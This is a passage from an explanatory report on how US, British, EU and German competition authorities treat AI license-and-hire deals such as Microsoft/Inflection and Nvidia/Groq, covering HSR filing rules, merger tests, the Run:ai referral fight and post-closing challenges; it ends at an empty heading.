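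In their published letters, FTC staff asked whether the owner of the technology was still allowed to use it. Under a viability test, they would instead ask whether the owner could still compete, which is closer to what matters for competition but hard to judge in advance. For example, Windsurf had just lost its founders and about 40 staff when Cognition decided it was worth buying.

In Question 13, the agencies ask the public to identify strategies that let investors "evade HSR filing requirements" and to suggest revisions. They also ask whether the current rules "adequately capture" licensing agreements, acquihires and reverse acquihires, and if so, how, but do not define these deals. They say they might change the rules for "certain" purchases of non-exclusive licenses, without specifying which.

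The request covers both what companies must tell the agencies on the HSR form and who has to file one. License-and-hire deals mainly raise the question of who has to file. Haynes Boone's *HSR Update* (2026) notes that the request goes beyond even the large overhaul of the form that took effect in 2025.

### The comments for and against

The agencies received 55 comments by the May 26 deadline. Most of the prominent comments that discuss license-and-hire deals oppose new filing duties. Several come from groups that represent technology companies or startups, which have an interest in the outcome.

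#### The burden on ordinary hiring and licensing

The critics' main practical worry is that a broad rule would catch everyday business. Engine's *The FTC and DOJ Want to Rewrite Merger Filing Rules* argues that startups routinely hire people and license technology, and that a loose definition could hurt them more than it hurts large companies. Engine, which lobbies for startups, also cites an analysis of roughly 12,000 startup outcomes between 2002 and 2020, in which 61% of the startups were sold, 35% failed and 4% went public. Anything that makes a sale slower or riskier therefore affects the most common way for founders and investors to get paid.

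The law firm Davis Polk (2026) similarly expects the agencies to have trouble defining acquihires and non-exclusive licenses in a way that covers them without requiring filings for many ordinary deals.

The severity of the problem depends on which deals the rule covers. Large companies constantly sign non-exclusive licenses for patents and software, and some cost more than the filing threshold. If every such license needed a filing, the critics would be right. A rule limited to deals that combine a large license fee with the hiring of much of the licensor's staff would cover far fewer. Buyers have announced only about ten well-known such deals since March 2024, compared with more than 1,900 reported transactions in fiscal 2025 alone.

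The narrower rule is also difficult to write because it must specify how many employees have to move before it applies. A threshold of half the staff would miss Amazon's deal with Covariant, and future buyers could stop at 49%. CCIA warns that a vague standard might encourage companies to design deals around it, but a precise one might too. The agencies could reduce the problem by also counting founders and senior researchers, though this would lead to more arguments about who is senior.

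#### Whether the deals need watching at all

In its *Comments to DOJ and FTC Regarding Making Improvements to the Premerger Notification* (2026), ITIF, a technology policy think tank, answers question 13 by arguing that licensing doesn't ordinarily reduce competition. It says hiring is extremely unlikely to do so because technology companies recruit in a large, global labor market. ITIF adds that the agencies can still challenge a harmful deal afterward, and that there is no general problem of "unscrambling the eggs". Ferguson disagrees on the last point, and told MLex that unwinding completed deals can be difficult.

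CCIA describes the deals as a "soft landing" for startups that can't grow on their own, since their specialists can continue the work elsewhere. That description fits Adept much better than Groq. CCIA also cites research that inventors are 20% more likely to leave after a startup acquisition, which might explain why a buyer would rather negotiate with the people it wants, but the research concerns biotechnology. Neither argument shows that agencies shouldn't be notified of a deal in advance. Companies have to report ordinary acquisitions too, including the many that do no harm.

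Other critics focused more on procedure. Writing for NetChoice, a trade association of internet companies, Hedger (2026) argued in *HSR Comments of NetChoice on Docket ID FTC 2026 0298 0001* that any change on acquihires should go through a full rulemaking, with economic analysis and close attention to the statute. ICLE, a law and economics research center, asked the agencies to publish their own analysis of which information would help them most in screening deals.

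#### The case for more disclosure

The attorneys general of California, Connecticut, Rhode Island, Washington state and Washington, D.C., supported bringing back the longer form and adding to it. Their letter, submitted by the California Attorney General (2026), responds to the whole request, not just question 13. In a summary of the letter, the California Attorney General argues that companies sometimes make a series of small acquisitions to gather talent, and that filers should disclose more about past deals so regulators can see the pattern.

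The request would add information to filings that companies already have to make, and wouldn't necessarily require a filing for a license-and-hire deal. Under such a rule, Nvidia might have had to list its deals with Groq and Poolside when it filed for its purchase of Hugging Face. The agencies would have learned about both deals too late to review them before closing, but would have seen them alongside the new purchase.

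Washington, Colorado and California have passed laws that require companies to send the state a copy of their federal merger filing, so these laws don't cover deals that need no federal filing.

### The court ruling and the next rule

On February 12, 2026, a federal district court in Texas struck down the longer HSR form in a lawsuit brought by the US Chamber of Commerce and other business groups. The form required filers to explain the deal's rationale, describe their competing products and main customers, and submit more internal documents. The FTC estimated that it added 68 hours to the average filing, according to Engine. The ruling didn't change whether license-and-hire deals had to be reported, because the form was never meant to bring them into the system.

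The ruling still matters because the court's reasons would also apply to a new rule. The court held that the FTC had exceeded its authority and hadn't justified the added burden. A&O Shearman's *The HSR rollercoaster* highlights two problems. The FTC couldn't name any illegal merger in 46 years that the new form would have prevented. The form also imposed costs on every filer, although the FTC estimated that only 8% of reported deals need further investigation.

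A filing rule for license-and-hire deals would do better on the second problem if the FTC kept it narrow, because it would affect few companies. It might do worse on the first problem, because the FTC would have to show that some of these deals violate antitrust law, and neither agency has yet shown that any do. The FTC would also have to persuade a court that the word "assets" in the Act can cover a team and a non-exclusive license. A&O Shearman expects an "uphill battle".

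The FTC appealed the ruling, but in March the appeals court refused to reinstate the form during the appeal. In May, the American Antitrust Institute's *AAI Letter re HSR Rule Litigation* (2026) urged FTC officials to recommend pursuing the appeal vigorously. The same month, the FTC asked the court for a pause, saying it was "seriously considering potential revisions" to the filing requirements. It aimed to publish any proposed rule by the end of 2026, according to Squire Patton Boggs' *HSR Update* (2026). The Fifth Circuit's *Unpublished Order* (2026) paused the case through December 31.

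Government lawyers told the court on July 24 that the FTC was still evaluating the comments as it decided whether to write a rule (U.S. Department of Justice, *Defendants Status Report*, 2026). No proposal seems to have become public by December 5, less than four weeks before the FTC's own target.

The Chamber of Commerce has already objected that the agencies framed their questions around the vacated form, arguing that the old form is the only valid baseline, according to National Law Review's *HSR Form Dispute* (2026). That suggests another lawsuit is possible if the FTC brings back much of what the court struck down.

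Even without a lawsuit, a new rule would take time. Haynes Boone thinks one could take effect in 2027, while A&O Shearman expects early to mid-2028. The closest precedent is probably the FTC's rule on drug patents, which took effect 16 months after it was proposed. On that schedule, a proposal published at the end of December 2026 would take effect around the end of April 2028. The FTC has finished narrow changes in five or six months, but those changes didn't require it to define a new kind of acquisition.

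### Politics and the agencies' independence

Democratic Senators Warren, Wyden and Blumenthal wrote to both agencies in February 2026, arguing that license-and-hire deals in general "further consolidate the Big Tech industry" and could raise prices and stifle innovation. *FTC Eyes Reverse Acquihires in AI Sector*, from the center-right think tank American Action Forum, quotes them as urging the agencies to investigate the deals closely and "block or reverse them should they violate antitrust law". The think tank prefers that the agencies first study why companies choose this structure and base any guidance on the results.

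The DOJ's antitrust division changed leaders in the same month. Its head, Gail Slater, announced her departure on February 12, less than a year after taking office. A senior deputy had left days earlier, and there were reports of friction between the division and the administration over particular cases, according to Goodwin. Omeed Assefi became acting head. The change evidently didn't end the Groq investigation, which the New York Times reported was still under way in September.

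Goodwin advises companies with politically sensitive deals to expect that people outside the agencies may influence the result. Such influence could help or hurt license-and-hire deals in AI. The administration regards mergers and acquisitions as vital to AI innovation, but some of its enforcers worry that large companies are absorbing their future rivals.

A Supreme Court decision has also left the FTC as beholden to the White House as the DOJ is, according to Law360's *FTC Chair Defends Overlapping Antitrust Authorities*. The case was presumably *Trump v. Slaughter*, about whether the president could fire an FTC commissioner without cause. Ferguson has defended the FTC's continuing role in antitrust. But if the White House favors a deal, companies now have less reason to fear that the FTC will disagree.

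#### Do companies still need to avoid review?

Ferguson argues that companies have no reason to use these structures under the Trump administration. "You get a fair shake at the commission," he told MLex, and he promised not to hold up legal deals. In January he had blamed the structures on the Biden administration, which he said "was trying to block all deals".

Ferguson's claim has some merit, but less than he suggests. According to a 2025 paper cited by American Action Forum, there were 5 challenges to startup acquisitions between 2011 and 2019, and 14 between 2020 and 2023. The increase is real, but Trump was president for one of those last four years, and 14 challenges are far fewer than the total number of deals.

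The timing is a bigger problem for this explanation. Nvidia made its deals with Groq and Poolside, the two largest known license-and-hire deals, well after Trump took office. If fear of Biden's regulators had been the main reason for the structure, companies should have been giving it up by then. Companies may distrust Ferguson's promise, or they may have other reasons, such as not wanting to buy the whole company.

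Speed is another likely reason, because even a fair review can take most of a year. Ferguson can also promise fair treatment only at his own agency, but the DOJ has been examining Nvidia's deals with Groq and Hugging Face.

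## How have regulators in Britain and the European Union responded?

In 2024 the British, EU and German competition authorities each concluded that Microsoft's deal with Inflection counted as a merger, although Microsoft had hired staff and licensed technology without buying the company. None of them blocked the deal. Britain's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) cleared it, the European Commission lost its chance to review it because of a court ruling, and Germany's Federal Cartel Office found that Inflection had too few users in Germany for it to review the deal.

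### Why Britain counted the deal as a merger

Companies don't have to report mergers to the CMA, so it has staff who look for deals worth examining, and they picked out Microsoft's deal with Inflection. The CMA asked for comments on April 24, 2024, five weeks after Microsoft announced the hiring, and opened a formal inquiry on July 16, according to its *Microsoft / Inflection inquiry* (2024). It cleared the deal on September 4 and published its full reasons in October. Sullivan & Cromwell's *UK Merger Control* (2024) calls this the first published decision by any competition authority on an "acquihire".

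Under the Enterprise Act 2002, a merger takes place when two enterprises come under common ownership or control. An enterprise is "the activities, or part of the activities, of a business", so it doesn't have to be a company. But it has to be more than what the UK Supreme Court called "bare assets" in a 2015 case about the ferry operator SeaFrance, such as equipment and staff that a company acquires separately on the open market. Acquired assets and staff count as an enterprise if they are worth more because another business had been using them together, and if some of that business's activity continues under the new owner.

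According to the CMA's *Microsoft Corporation's hiring of certain former employees of Inflection* (2024), the people mattered most. Nearly all of Inflection's employees moved, taking with them the know-how to build its models and its chatbot, Pi. Because AI technology goes out of date quickly, the CMA considered developers the core of any AI business and thought the existing intellectual property would soon lose its value without them. It concluded that acquiring the core team and its know-how would have been enough on its own.

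Other facts strengthened the case. The license covered all the intellectual property for developing models and chatbots that Inflection held before the deal. Inflection and its shareholders had also agreed, for a fee, not to sue over the hiring, and Microsoft's job offers depended on that agreement. Microsoft agreed to lend some of Inflection's former engineers back to it temporarily to help its new staff, which is good evidence that the know-how had moved to Microsoft.

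Microsoft replied that the employees had each chosen to resign and that no offer depended on anyone else accepting. It said it had taken the license only so they could use what they knew without risking a lawsuit. The CMA didn't think this changed the economic result, which was that the core of the team had moved. It added that the lack of conditions proved little, because in such a competitive labor market a company would want good engineers even if their colleagues stayed behind.

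Microsoft's best argument was that Inflection still owned its technology, could license it to others, and was still running its chatbot, Pi. Nine days before the ruling, Inflection announced a limit on free use of Pi while it built up its services for businesses, and Microsoft cited this as evidence that Inflection still decided Pi's future. The CMA answered that acquiring part of a business is enough to count as a merger. Inflection kept Pi, but the team that had developed it was now doing similar consumer work on Microsoft's assistant, Copilot.

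Microsoft also said it hadn't wanted to buy the whole company, because it had no use for a second chatbot, Pi's users or another trademark. In the United States such an explanation could matter a lot, since the FTC's rule against avoiding a filing depends on the parties' purpose. The CMA found that Microsoft's internal documents supported the explanation "to an extent", but it could find a merger regardless of the motive.

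The ruling is a less secure precedent than its length suggests. The CMA removed nearly all its quotations from Microsoft's board papers before publishing the ruling, so outsiders can't judge how clearly those papers showed a plan to continue Inflection's work. The ruling also came at the first stage of the inquiry, when the CMA needs only to believe that there is, or may be, a merger. No court has tested the reasoning, and Microsoft had little reason to appeal because the CMA had cleared the deal.

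### How a little-used chatbot met the British threshold

The CMA also needs a link between the merger and the UK. Inflection's UK revenue was too low for the turnover test, so the CMA used the share of supply test. A merger meets this test if both companies supply the same kind of product or service in the UK, they together account for at least 25% of its supply, and the merger increases that share. The CMA has wide discretion over how to define the product and measure the share.

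In this case the CMA counted visits to chatbot websites in February 2024. Microsoft and Inflection together had 60% to 70% of them, of which Inflection contributed at most 5%. The total was that high because the CMA included visits to OpenAI's ChatGPT in Microsoft's share, reasoning that a 2019 investment had allowed Microsoft to influence OpenAI's policy. The CMA was still investigating the partnership between Microsoft and OpenAI separately and had not decided whether it was a merger.

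Microsoft objected that employees have no market share and that Pi's users had stayed with Inflection. The CMA replied that Pi's share just before the deal was the best available measure of the business that had moved. That measure is a little awkward because people could still visit Pi on Inflection's site, but it follows from treating the development team as the business.

Since January 2025 the CMA has been able to review some mergers involving a very large company without such an overlap. Under the Digital Markets, Competition and Consumers Act 2024, it can do so if one party has at least a 33% share of supply and more than £350 million of UK turnover, and the other has some link to the UK, such as customers there. This makes it easier to review a large company's deal with a startup in a different line of business, but the CMA must still show that an enterprise has changed hands.

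### Why Britain cleared it

The CMA then asked whether the deal created a realistic prospect of a substantial loss of competition, either in consumer chatbots or in the models behind them. It found that Pi was about as accurate as many competitors and stood out for its emotional intelligence, but had failed to build or keep a large user base. Rival developers didn't see Inflection's chatbot as a serious competitor, and they could easily have copied the features Inflection was working on if users came to value them.

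Inflection had also started offering its models to businesses, but that work was at an early stage. None of the potential customers who had looked at the models named a feature that made them more attractive than established suppliers' models.

These findings are specific to Inflection, and the CMA did not suggest that license-and-hire deals are generally harmless. Similar findings about Groq would have been harder to support if OpenAI was indeed considering its chips.

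### Why the European Commission called it a concentration

The EU Merger Regulation calls a merger a "concentration" and defines it as a lasting change in who controls all or part of a business, whether through shares, assets, a contract or some other means. A license-and-hire deal can therefore qualify even if the buyer acquires no shares.

The Commission said in a statement of September 18, 2024 (republished by IEU Monitoring, 2024) that the Inflection deal involved all the assets needed to transfer Inflection's position in AI models and chatbots to Microsoft. It also relied on Inflection's announcement, on the day of the deal, that the company would shift its focus to its AI studio for businesses.

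The second reason depends on what the remaining company does next. If a startup kept developing the same product with a new team, the Commission would have a weaker argument that the startup's market position had passed to the buyer. The Commission never had to defend its view, because the case ended without a decision.

The deal fell below the EU's turnover thresholds for notification, so the Commission couldn't review it on its own initiative. Under Article 22 of the merger regulation, however, member states can ask the Commission to examine a merger below the thresholds if it affects trade between them and threatens to significantly affect competition in their territory. In July 2024 the Commission invited them to do so, and seven did. It had until September 19 to decide whether to accept their requests.

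### How the Illumina and Grail judgment ended the EU case

In April 2021, the Commission agreed to review Illumina's purchase of Grail, an unrelated deal between two American companies. Illumina makes gene-sequencing machines, and Grail develops blood tests for cancer. France had requested the review, although its own law gave it no power to review the deal. On September 3, 2024, the EU's Court of Justice annulled the Commission's decision and a lower court's ruling upholding it (Autorité de la concurrence, 2024).

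The court held that a member state can't refer a deal it isn't competent to review under its own merger rules, though a state with no merger rules can still make referrals. According to Willkie's *Top EU Court Annuls European Commission Block of Illumina/Grail Acquisition* (2024), national authorities had also used Article 22 this way until 2021, when the Commission began inviting wider referrals. The law firm adds that Article 22 was not meant as a "corrective mechanism" for deals outside the Commission's jurisdiction.

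Three days after the judgment, the European Commission withdrew its remaining decisions on Illumina, including its prohibition of the purchase (*Commission decision withdrawing decisions in cases M.10188*, 2024). The seven countries then withdrew their requests about Inflection. The Dutch competition authority, ACM, explained that it had no power to review the deal because the deal was below the Dutch thresholds.

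The judgment came 16 days before the Commission's deadline on Inflection. If it had come a month later, the Commission would probably have accepted the requests and might then have had to drop the case. The court didn't consider the Commission's view on whether a license-and-hire deal is a concentration.

### Why Germany found a merger it couldn't review

After the EU case ended, Germany's Federal Cartel Office (Bundeskartellamt) examined whether it could review the deal itself. It looked at Microsoft's contracts with Inflection and its shareholders. The office concluded in *Taking over employees may be subject to merger control in Germany* (November 29, 2024) that hiring the workforce and obtaining the right to use Inflection's key intellectual property amounted to a "de facto takeover".

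Inflection's turnover in Germany was below the ordinary thresholds. Clifford Chance's *Taking over employees can be subject to merger control* (2024) infers that the Federal Cartel Office counted all of Inflection's turnover, because it saw the staff and the agreements as the startup's entire competitive potential. If a buyer took only one team, the office would presumably count only the turnover connected with that team.

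Germany also has a threshold based on price, introduced to cover companies that are valuable before they earn much. The office can review a merger worth more than €400 million if the target has substantial operations in Germany. It found that Microsoft had paid more than that, which gives some official support to the press figure of $650 million, or about €600 million at the time. But it closed the case because it judged that Pi had too few German users.

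Pi's share of 5% or less was therefore enough for Britain to review the deal, because Microsoft and OpenAI already had such a large share. Germany, however, could review it only if Inflection itself had a substantial presence there.

The German ruling may still affect later deals more than the British one, because companies must notify the German office of any merger that meets its thresholds and wait for clearance. Google's payments for Character.AI and Windsurf and Nvidia's for Poolside were all several times €400 million. For deals of that size, the difficult questions are how much of the business moves and how much of it is in Germany.

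### What national call-in powers change

A call-in power lets a national authority review a merger below its normal thresholds. Italy's authority, for example, can require companies to notify such a deal if it sees concrete risks to competition and the deal meets other legal conditions. If an authority can review a deal itself, it can arguably also refer the deal to the Commission without breaching the Illumina judgment.

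The Commission soon adopted that argument. After losing in Illumina, it began encouraging referrals based on call-in powers, according to Weil's *Catch me if you can*. If enough countries pass call-in laws, the Commission can recover some of its earlier reach without a change to EU law. ACM, which had just had to withdraw its Inflection request, also wanted a call-in power.

By June 2026 nine EU countries had call-in powers and another 12 were due to get them, according to Geoffrey Gray, a member of Ireland's competition authority. *Nvidia defeat would be 'huge headache' for merger call-ins, Irish official says* (Boyce, 2026) quotes him as calling the powers "pro-business", because Ireland and other countries had introduced them while raising their ordinary review thresholds. Ireland's thresholds were due to rise on July 1, and Gray expected about half of the country's roughly 100 mergers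 a year to drop out of review.

Authorities have rarely used the powers. Apart from Italy, nearly all of the nine had called in only one merger, Gray said. The powers also apply to a license-and-hire deal only if national law treats it as a merger. The Commission's and Germany's views on Inflection make that easier to argue, but they don't bind the other countries.

### Nvidia, Run:ai and the fight over referrals

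The main test of the Commission's new approach is a case about Nvidia's purchase of Run:ai, an Israeli startup whose software divides computing work among the GPUs in a data center. Nvidia agreed to pay $700 million for the startup in 2024. It was an ordinary purchase, and the two companies had worked together since 2020, according to Wolters Kluwer's *The Italian Competition Authority refers to the Commission the Nvidia/Run:ai acquisition*. Run:ai's revenue was negligible, so the deal was below both the EU and the Italian thresholds.

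Italy's competition authority required Nvidia to notify it of the Run:ai acquisition, then asked the European Commission to take over the review. The Commission agreed on October 31, 2024, less than two months after the Illumina judgment. Nvidia notified the Commission of the deal on November 15, according to EU Reporter's *Commission approves acquisition of Run:ai by NVIDIA*, and the Commission approved it without conditions on December 20.

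The Commission had worried that Nvidia might make its GPUs work less well with software that competed with Run:ai's. It found that Nvidia was dominant in data center GPUs but had neither the technical ability nor the incentive to do this, according to Data Center Dynamics' *European Commission approves Nvidia's acquisition of Run:ai*. Run:ai also had no significant position in its own market, and customers had enough alternatives. Run:ai announced on December 30 that the purchase was complete, according to Republic World's *Nvidia Closes $700 Million Run:ai Acquisition After Regulatory Hurdles* (2024).

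#### Why Nvidia sued after winning approval

Eleven days later, Nvidia asked the EU's General Court to annul the decision to accept Italy's request. The purchase no longer depended on the result, but Nvidia told the judges that the Commission's position affected all its transactions "now and in the future" (Boyce, 2026, *Nvidia-Run:ai referral an 'unlawful attempt' to expand EU's merger powers, judges told*).

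The Official Journal of the European Union's *Case T-15/25* (2025) summarizes Nvidia's two arguments. The first is that Article 22 doesn't allow referrals based on call-in powers that are loosely defined, discretionary and used after the event, and that accepting such a referral breached the Illumina judgment. The second is that Italy made its request too late. The court could decide the case on the second argument without settling whether referrals based on such powers are lawful in general.

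The Commission's reply to the first argument is that Italy had the power to review Nvidia's purchase, whereas France had no power to review Illumina's. Nvidia's stronger argument is that companies can't know which authorities can review a deal if an authority may call in almost any deal it considers risky. The Court of Justice stressed in the Illumina case that companies need to know this in advance.

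At a hearing in March 2026, the judges asked why Nvidia hadn't challenged Italy's call-in in the Italian courts (Boyce, 2026, *Nvidia quizzed by EU judges on why it didn't appeal Italian call-in*). The question suggests that the Commission could win on the ground that Italy's use of its power stands unless someone overturns it, though judges' questions don't reliably predict their rulings.

The European Commission announced that the General Court had upheld another Article 22 referral since Illumina, in a case brought by the drinks company Brasserie Nationale. The ruling helps the Commission only slightly, because the request came from Luxembourg, which had no merger control of its own, and the Illumina judgment had not ruled out referrals from such countries.

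Boyce and Crofts (2025) reported that the court allowed eight EU countries and Norway to support the Commission, and Chamber of Progress, a US technology lobby group, to support Nvidia. The case was still awaiting judgment in mid-June 2026, and no judgment seems to have become public by early December. The losing side could appeal to the Court of Justice.

A win for Nvidia may not reduce the number of reviews it faces. Countries with call-in powers could still use them, but they couldn't refer the deal to the Commission. Gray called the prospect of several national authorities reviewing the same deal at different times a "huge headache".

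The Commission is also revising its merger guidelines, which explain how it judges a merger's effects. It expects to finish by the end of 2026, according to Law360's *'Resilience,' Scale Up For Changes In EU Merger Overhaul*. The Merger Regulation, rather than the guidelines, defines a concentration and sets the rules for referrals, so the Run:ai judgment will probably matter more than the revised guidelines to a startup with little revenue.

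### How these tests differ from the US filing rule

The European authorities asked whether the hired employees and the license together made up a working business, whereas FTC staff have mostly judged each separately.

| Jurisdiction | What the buyer must acquire | Main size or local test | Must the parties file before closing? |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | Voting shares, assets, or control of a business that isn't a corporation | Value of the deal, from $133.9 million | Yes |
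| Britain | Part of the activities of a business | UK turnover or share of supply | No |
| European Union | Lasting control of all or part of a business | Turnover, or a referral from a member state | Yes, above the turnover thresholds |
| Germany | In the Inflection case, the staff and the use of key technology | Turnover, or a price above €400 million and substantial German operations | Yes |

The biggest practical difference is that FTC staff have usually treated the word "non-exclusive" as decisive, while the CMA gave it little weight once the people who kept the technology up to date had left. The CMA's test is closer to the accounting standard under which Alphabet recorded its deal with Character.AI as a business combination.

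The European approach is harder to apply in advance. Inflection was an easy case because nearly everyone left, but none of the three authorities specified how many people have to move. It is unclear whether Amazon's hiring of about a quarter of Covariant's staff, including the founders, would be enough. This uncertainty matters more in Germany, where companies can be penalized for failing to file, than in Britain, where they face no such penalty.

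The gaps in European merger review also differ from those in the US. A US filing rule that covered license-and-hire deals would apply to any of the large ones, even if the startup had no revenue. The European authorities already regard some of these deals as mergers, but often can't review them because the startup has too little business in their territory. In Britain, the CMA could review the Inflection deal, but it ruled more than five months after Microsoft announced the hiring.

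## Can an agency challenge or undo a deal that was never reported?

Yes. The FTC and the DOJ can sue over an acquisition that breaks the antitrust laws whether or not the companies had to report it, even years after it closed. In August 2026 the FTC settled such a case against the property websites Zillow and Redfin, whose unreported deal combined a $100 million payment, a license and the hiring of staff. But no agency seems to have sued over a license-and-hire deal in AI, and even if one sued and won, it couldn't make the engineers go back to the startup.

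### Having to report a deal and breaking the law

When news reports describe a deal as avoiding antitrust review, they usually mean only that the companies don't have to file and wait. The deal can still be illegal. Companies that skip a required filing can owe penalties even if the deal is harmless. Under the U.S. Code, an agency can also challenge a reported deal "at any time", even if it took no action after the filing.

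Not filing still helps the buyer in practice, because the agency has to find out about the deal on its own, and by then the buyer may already have the staff and the technology.

### Section 7 of the Clayton Act

Section 7 bans acquisitions of shares or assets that may substantially lessen competition. In *United States v. Columbia Pictures Corporation* (1960), an early ruling on licenses, the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of New York said the government had to prove all four of these elements to win: that the buyer acquired assets, which product market the deal affected, which part of the country it affected, and that a substantial loss of competition was reasonably probable.

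#### Did the buyer acquire assets?

In 1957 the film studio Universal licensed its older films exclusively to Screen Gems, a Columbia subsidiary, for distribution to television stations for up to 14 years. The government challenged the deal under Section 7, which the companies argued covered only mergers and their equivalents. The court held that "assets" could mean "anything of value" and that a company could acquire them through a license. The government still lost, because it had claimed that feature films were a market of their own, and the evidence showed that they competed with other kinds of television programs.

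The ruling also mentions what looks like a license-and-hire deal from the 1950s. Screen Gems took the distribution rights to about 400 films "of very little value", mainly to get the services of Jerome Hyams, who was president of another distributor, and his organization. The case wasn't about that agreement, so the court didn't consider whether Section 7 covered it.

No court seems to have decided whether a non-exclusive license combined with hiring is an acquisition of assets. The agencies' 2017 guidelines on intellectual property give an enforcer some support, because under them the agencies consider a license's substance rather than its label, according to the National Law Review. The staff letters that exclude non-exclusive rights interpret "assets" for premerger reporting, as one published by the FTC specifies. A buyer would still quote them, because the HSR Act is part of the Clayton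 Act and also uses the word "assets."

Buyers can also cite *Western Geophysical Co. of America v. Bolt Assoc., Inc.* (1969), from the U.S. District Court for the District of Connecticut. Western had an exclusive license to a device for exploring under the seabed, but had to use its "best efforts" to sublicense it to others. The court held that this duty took the license outside Section 7. A non-exclusive licensee could argue that its deal is even less harmful, because the owner can license anyone. But unlike Western, a startup that keeps the right to license others has no duty to try, and it might license nobody after losing the engineers who could support a customer.

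The length of a license may matter too. In 1994 a magistrate judge in Illinois found that short-term exclusive licenses to syndicated articles weren't the kind of assets Congress had in mind, according to *Acquisition of Intellectual Property Rights (§ 5.7)*. For filings, FTC staff have taken the opposite view, that even a short exclusive license counts as an asset.

#### Was competition likely to suffer?

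PYMNTS points out that to challenge the 2024 deals with Inflection, Adept and Character.AI, an agency would have to define a market, show probable harm and prove that the deal caused it. That is difficult when the startup has few sales and its market is changing quickly.

The law leaves some room for such cases. *Reverse Acquihires and Section 7's Predictive Framework* (National Association of Attorneys General, 2026) notes that the Supreme Court reads Section 7 as concerned with "probabilities, not certainties". In the 2023 case over Illumina's purchase of Grail, an appeals court accepted a market that included research and development, although only one company had begun selling the kind of cancer test at issue. An agency might similarly define a market for developing inference chips.

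A non-exclusive license and voluntary job moves make harm harder to prove. The buyer can argue that its rivals may take the same license and the engineers were free to leave without a deal. The agency would have to show that the startup would probably have kept enough of its team to become a serious competitor. *Acquihires and Antitrust*, from the International Center for Law & Economics (ICLE), argues that moving talent affects a market too briefly for Section 7 to apply. That seems right for hiring alone, but less convincing when the buyer also licenses a rival's main technology for billions of dollars.

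### The Sherman Act and the FTC Act

Section 1 of the Sherman Act bans agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. An agency suing under it must prove such an agreement but doesn't have to prove an acquisition. A non-exclusive license and a waiver of non-compete agreements mostly remove restrictions, so the agency would look for other promises, such as a promise by the startup not to license its technology to the buyer's rivals or not to rebuild its team.

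Even such a promise can be legal. The Columbia Pictures court explained that a restriction is acceptable if it is reasonably necessary to a legitimate deal, doesn't unreasonably affect competition, and doesn't come from a company with monopoly power. Nvidia could have trouble meeting the last condition, since the European Commission found it dominant in data center GPUs.

Section 2 bans monopolization. The agency must prove that a company has monopoly power and gained or kept it by excluding rivals, not by competing well. Hiring good engineers is normally a way of competing. According to WilmerHale, FTC commissioner Meador has quoted a report suggesting that firms may hire talent "to preempt rivals from accessing it". That motive would be hard to show in Groq's case, because Nvidia announced a processor using Groq's technology within three months.

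The draft paper *2023 Merger Guidelines and High Tech Merger Enforcement* (2026) finds a "standstill" in Section 7 cases against the major platforms' technology deals, while the agencies have continued to bring Section 2 cases. According to the paper, the standstill exists because agencies can't support theories of future harm with the evidence available when companies propose a merger. An agency that sues later can see what happened after the deal.

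Waiting to challenge a deal can weaken an agency's case. The FTC sued Facebook, now Meta, under Section 2 over its purchases of Instagram and WhatsApp, and had emails in which Mark Zuckerberg wrote that "what we're really buying is time". It still lost at trial in 2025, because the judge found that Meta's services had come to resemble TikTok and YouTube and rejected the FTC's narrower market definition.

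Section 5 of the FTC Act bans "unfair methods of competition". In theory it may fit these deals best, because the FTC doesn't have to show an acquisition or monopoly power. But it's uncertain how far the section reaches beyond the other antitrust laws, and the DOJ, which is investigating the Groq deal, can't use it.

### The case against Zillow and Redfin

The closest precedent is a deal in apartment advertising. In February 2025 Zillow paid Redfin $100 million to end its contracts with apartment advertisers, help move them to Zillow, and stay out of the business for up to nine years. Under a license, Redfin would show only Zillow's apartment listings. Redfin then dismissed about 450 employees and helped Zillow hire some of them, according to Freshfields' summary of the complaint. Arnold & Porter's *FTC Places Redfin Back on the Market, Reverses Agreement With Zillow* (2026) explains that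 the deal was too small to report.

The FTC sued that September under Section 7, Section 1 and Section 5, and five states filed a similar case. The agencies said Zillow had acquired Redfin's assets, including its customer relationships and "key employees", as quoted in Axinn's *From Listings To Litigation* (2026). They also pointed out that Zillow had recorded the payment as an intangible asset, "Customer relationships". An agency could use how Nvidia accounted for the Groq deal in the same way. In the Columbia Pictures case, the court gave bookkeeping some weight as evidence but didn't treat it as conclusive.

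In May 2026 the judge refused to dismiss the case. In *Federal Trade Commission v. Zillow Group, Inc* (2026), the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Virginia called the alleged conduct "clearly anti-competitive", but didn't analyze the three claims separately. In July the judge declined to presume that the deal was an unlawful acquisition. The companies had argued that it was an open question whether the deal was a merger, according to Real Estate News (2026). They settled on August 24, the day the trial was due to start, and admitted nothing. So the case shows that the FTC is willing to treat employees as acquired assets, but not that a court would agree.

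The Zillow deal only partly resembles the AI deals. Its license ran in the opposite direction, from the paying company, Zillow, to Redfin. More importantly, Zillow paid a direct competitor to stop competing, and the judge's harsh criticism was about that payment. Neither Groq nor Poolside has announced a promise not to compete, and Nvidia says it took none of Groq's customer contracts. The full contracts aren't public, though, and a hidden promise not to compete would make either deal much easier to challenge.

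### How earlier challenges to completed deals ended

*Review of Consummated Mergers* (Calvani and Hedge, 2020) describes several of the older cases. In the most extreme one, the DOJ sued du Pont in 1949 for buying 23% of General Motors between 1917 and 1919, and won in the Supreme Court in 1957.

| Deal | Reported before closing? | Time from deal to lawsuit | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| du Pont and General Motors | No such duty existed | About 30 years | Government won |
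| Hearst and Medi-Span | Yes, but the FTC said documents were missing | About 3 years | Hearst agreed to sell Medi-Span |
| Chicago Bridge and Pitt-Des Moines | Yes | Under a year | Court upheld an order to sell part of the business in 2008 |
| Facebook and Instagram, WhatsApp | Yes | 8 and 6 years | FTC lost at trial |
| Parker-Hannifin and CLARCOR | Yes | Under a year | Settled with a small sale |
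| Zillow and Redfin | No, too small | Almost 8 months | Settled 11 months later |

These cases show that an agency can win after closing, though it can take years. The FTC sued over the Chicago Bridge deal in October 2001, more than six years before the court upheld its order. Because the cases were selected, they aren't a basis for estimating how often agencies win.

All of them except Zillow's agreement involved a purchase of shares or a whole business, so the agency had no trouble proving an acquisition and could ask for the business back. Both would be harder with a license-and-hire deal.

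It is unclear whether a court should judge an old deal by conditions at the time of the deal or at the time of the lawsuit. Calvani and Hedge quote a leading treatise that generally favors the time of the deal, but makes an exception for minority stakes and "temporary acquisitions of assets". A time-limited license might fit that exception, in which case an agency could rely on what happened to the remaining company after its staff left.

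### What a court could order

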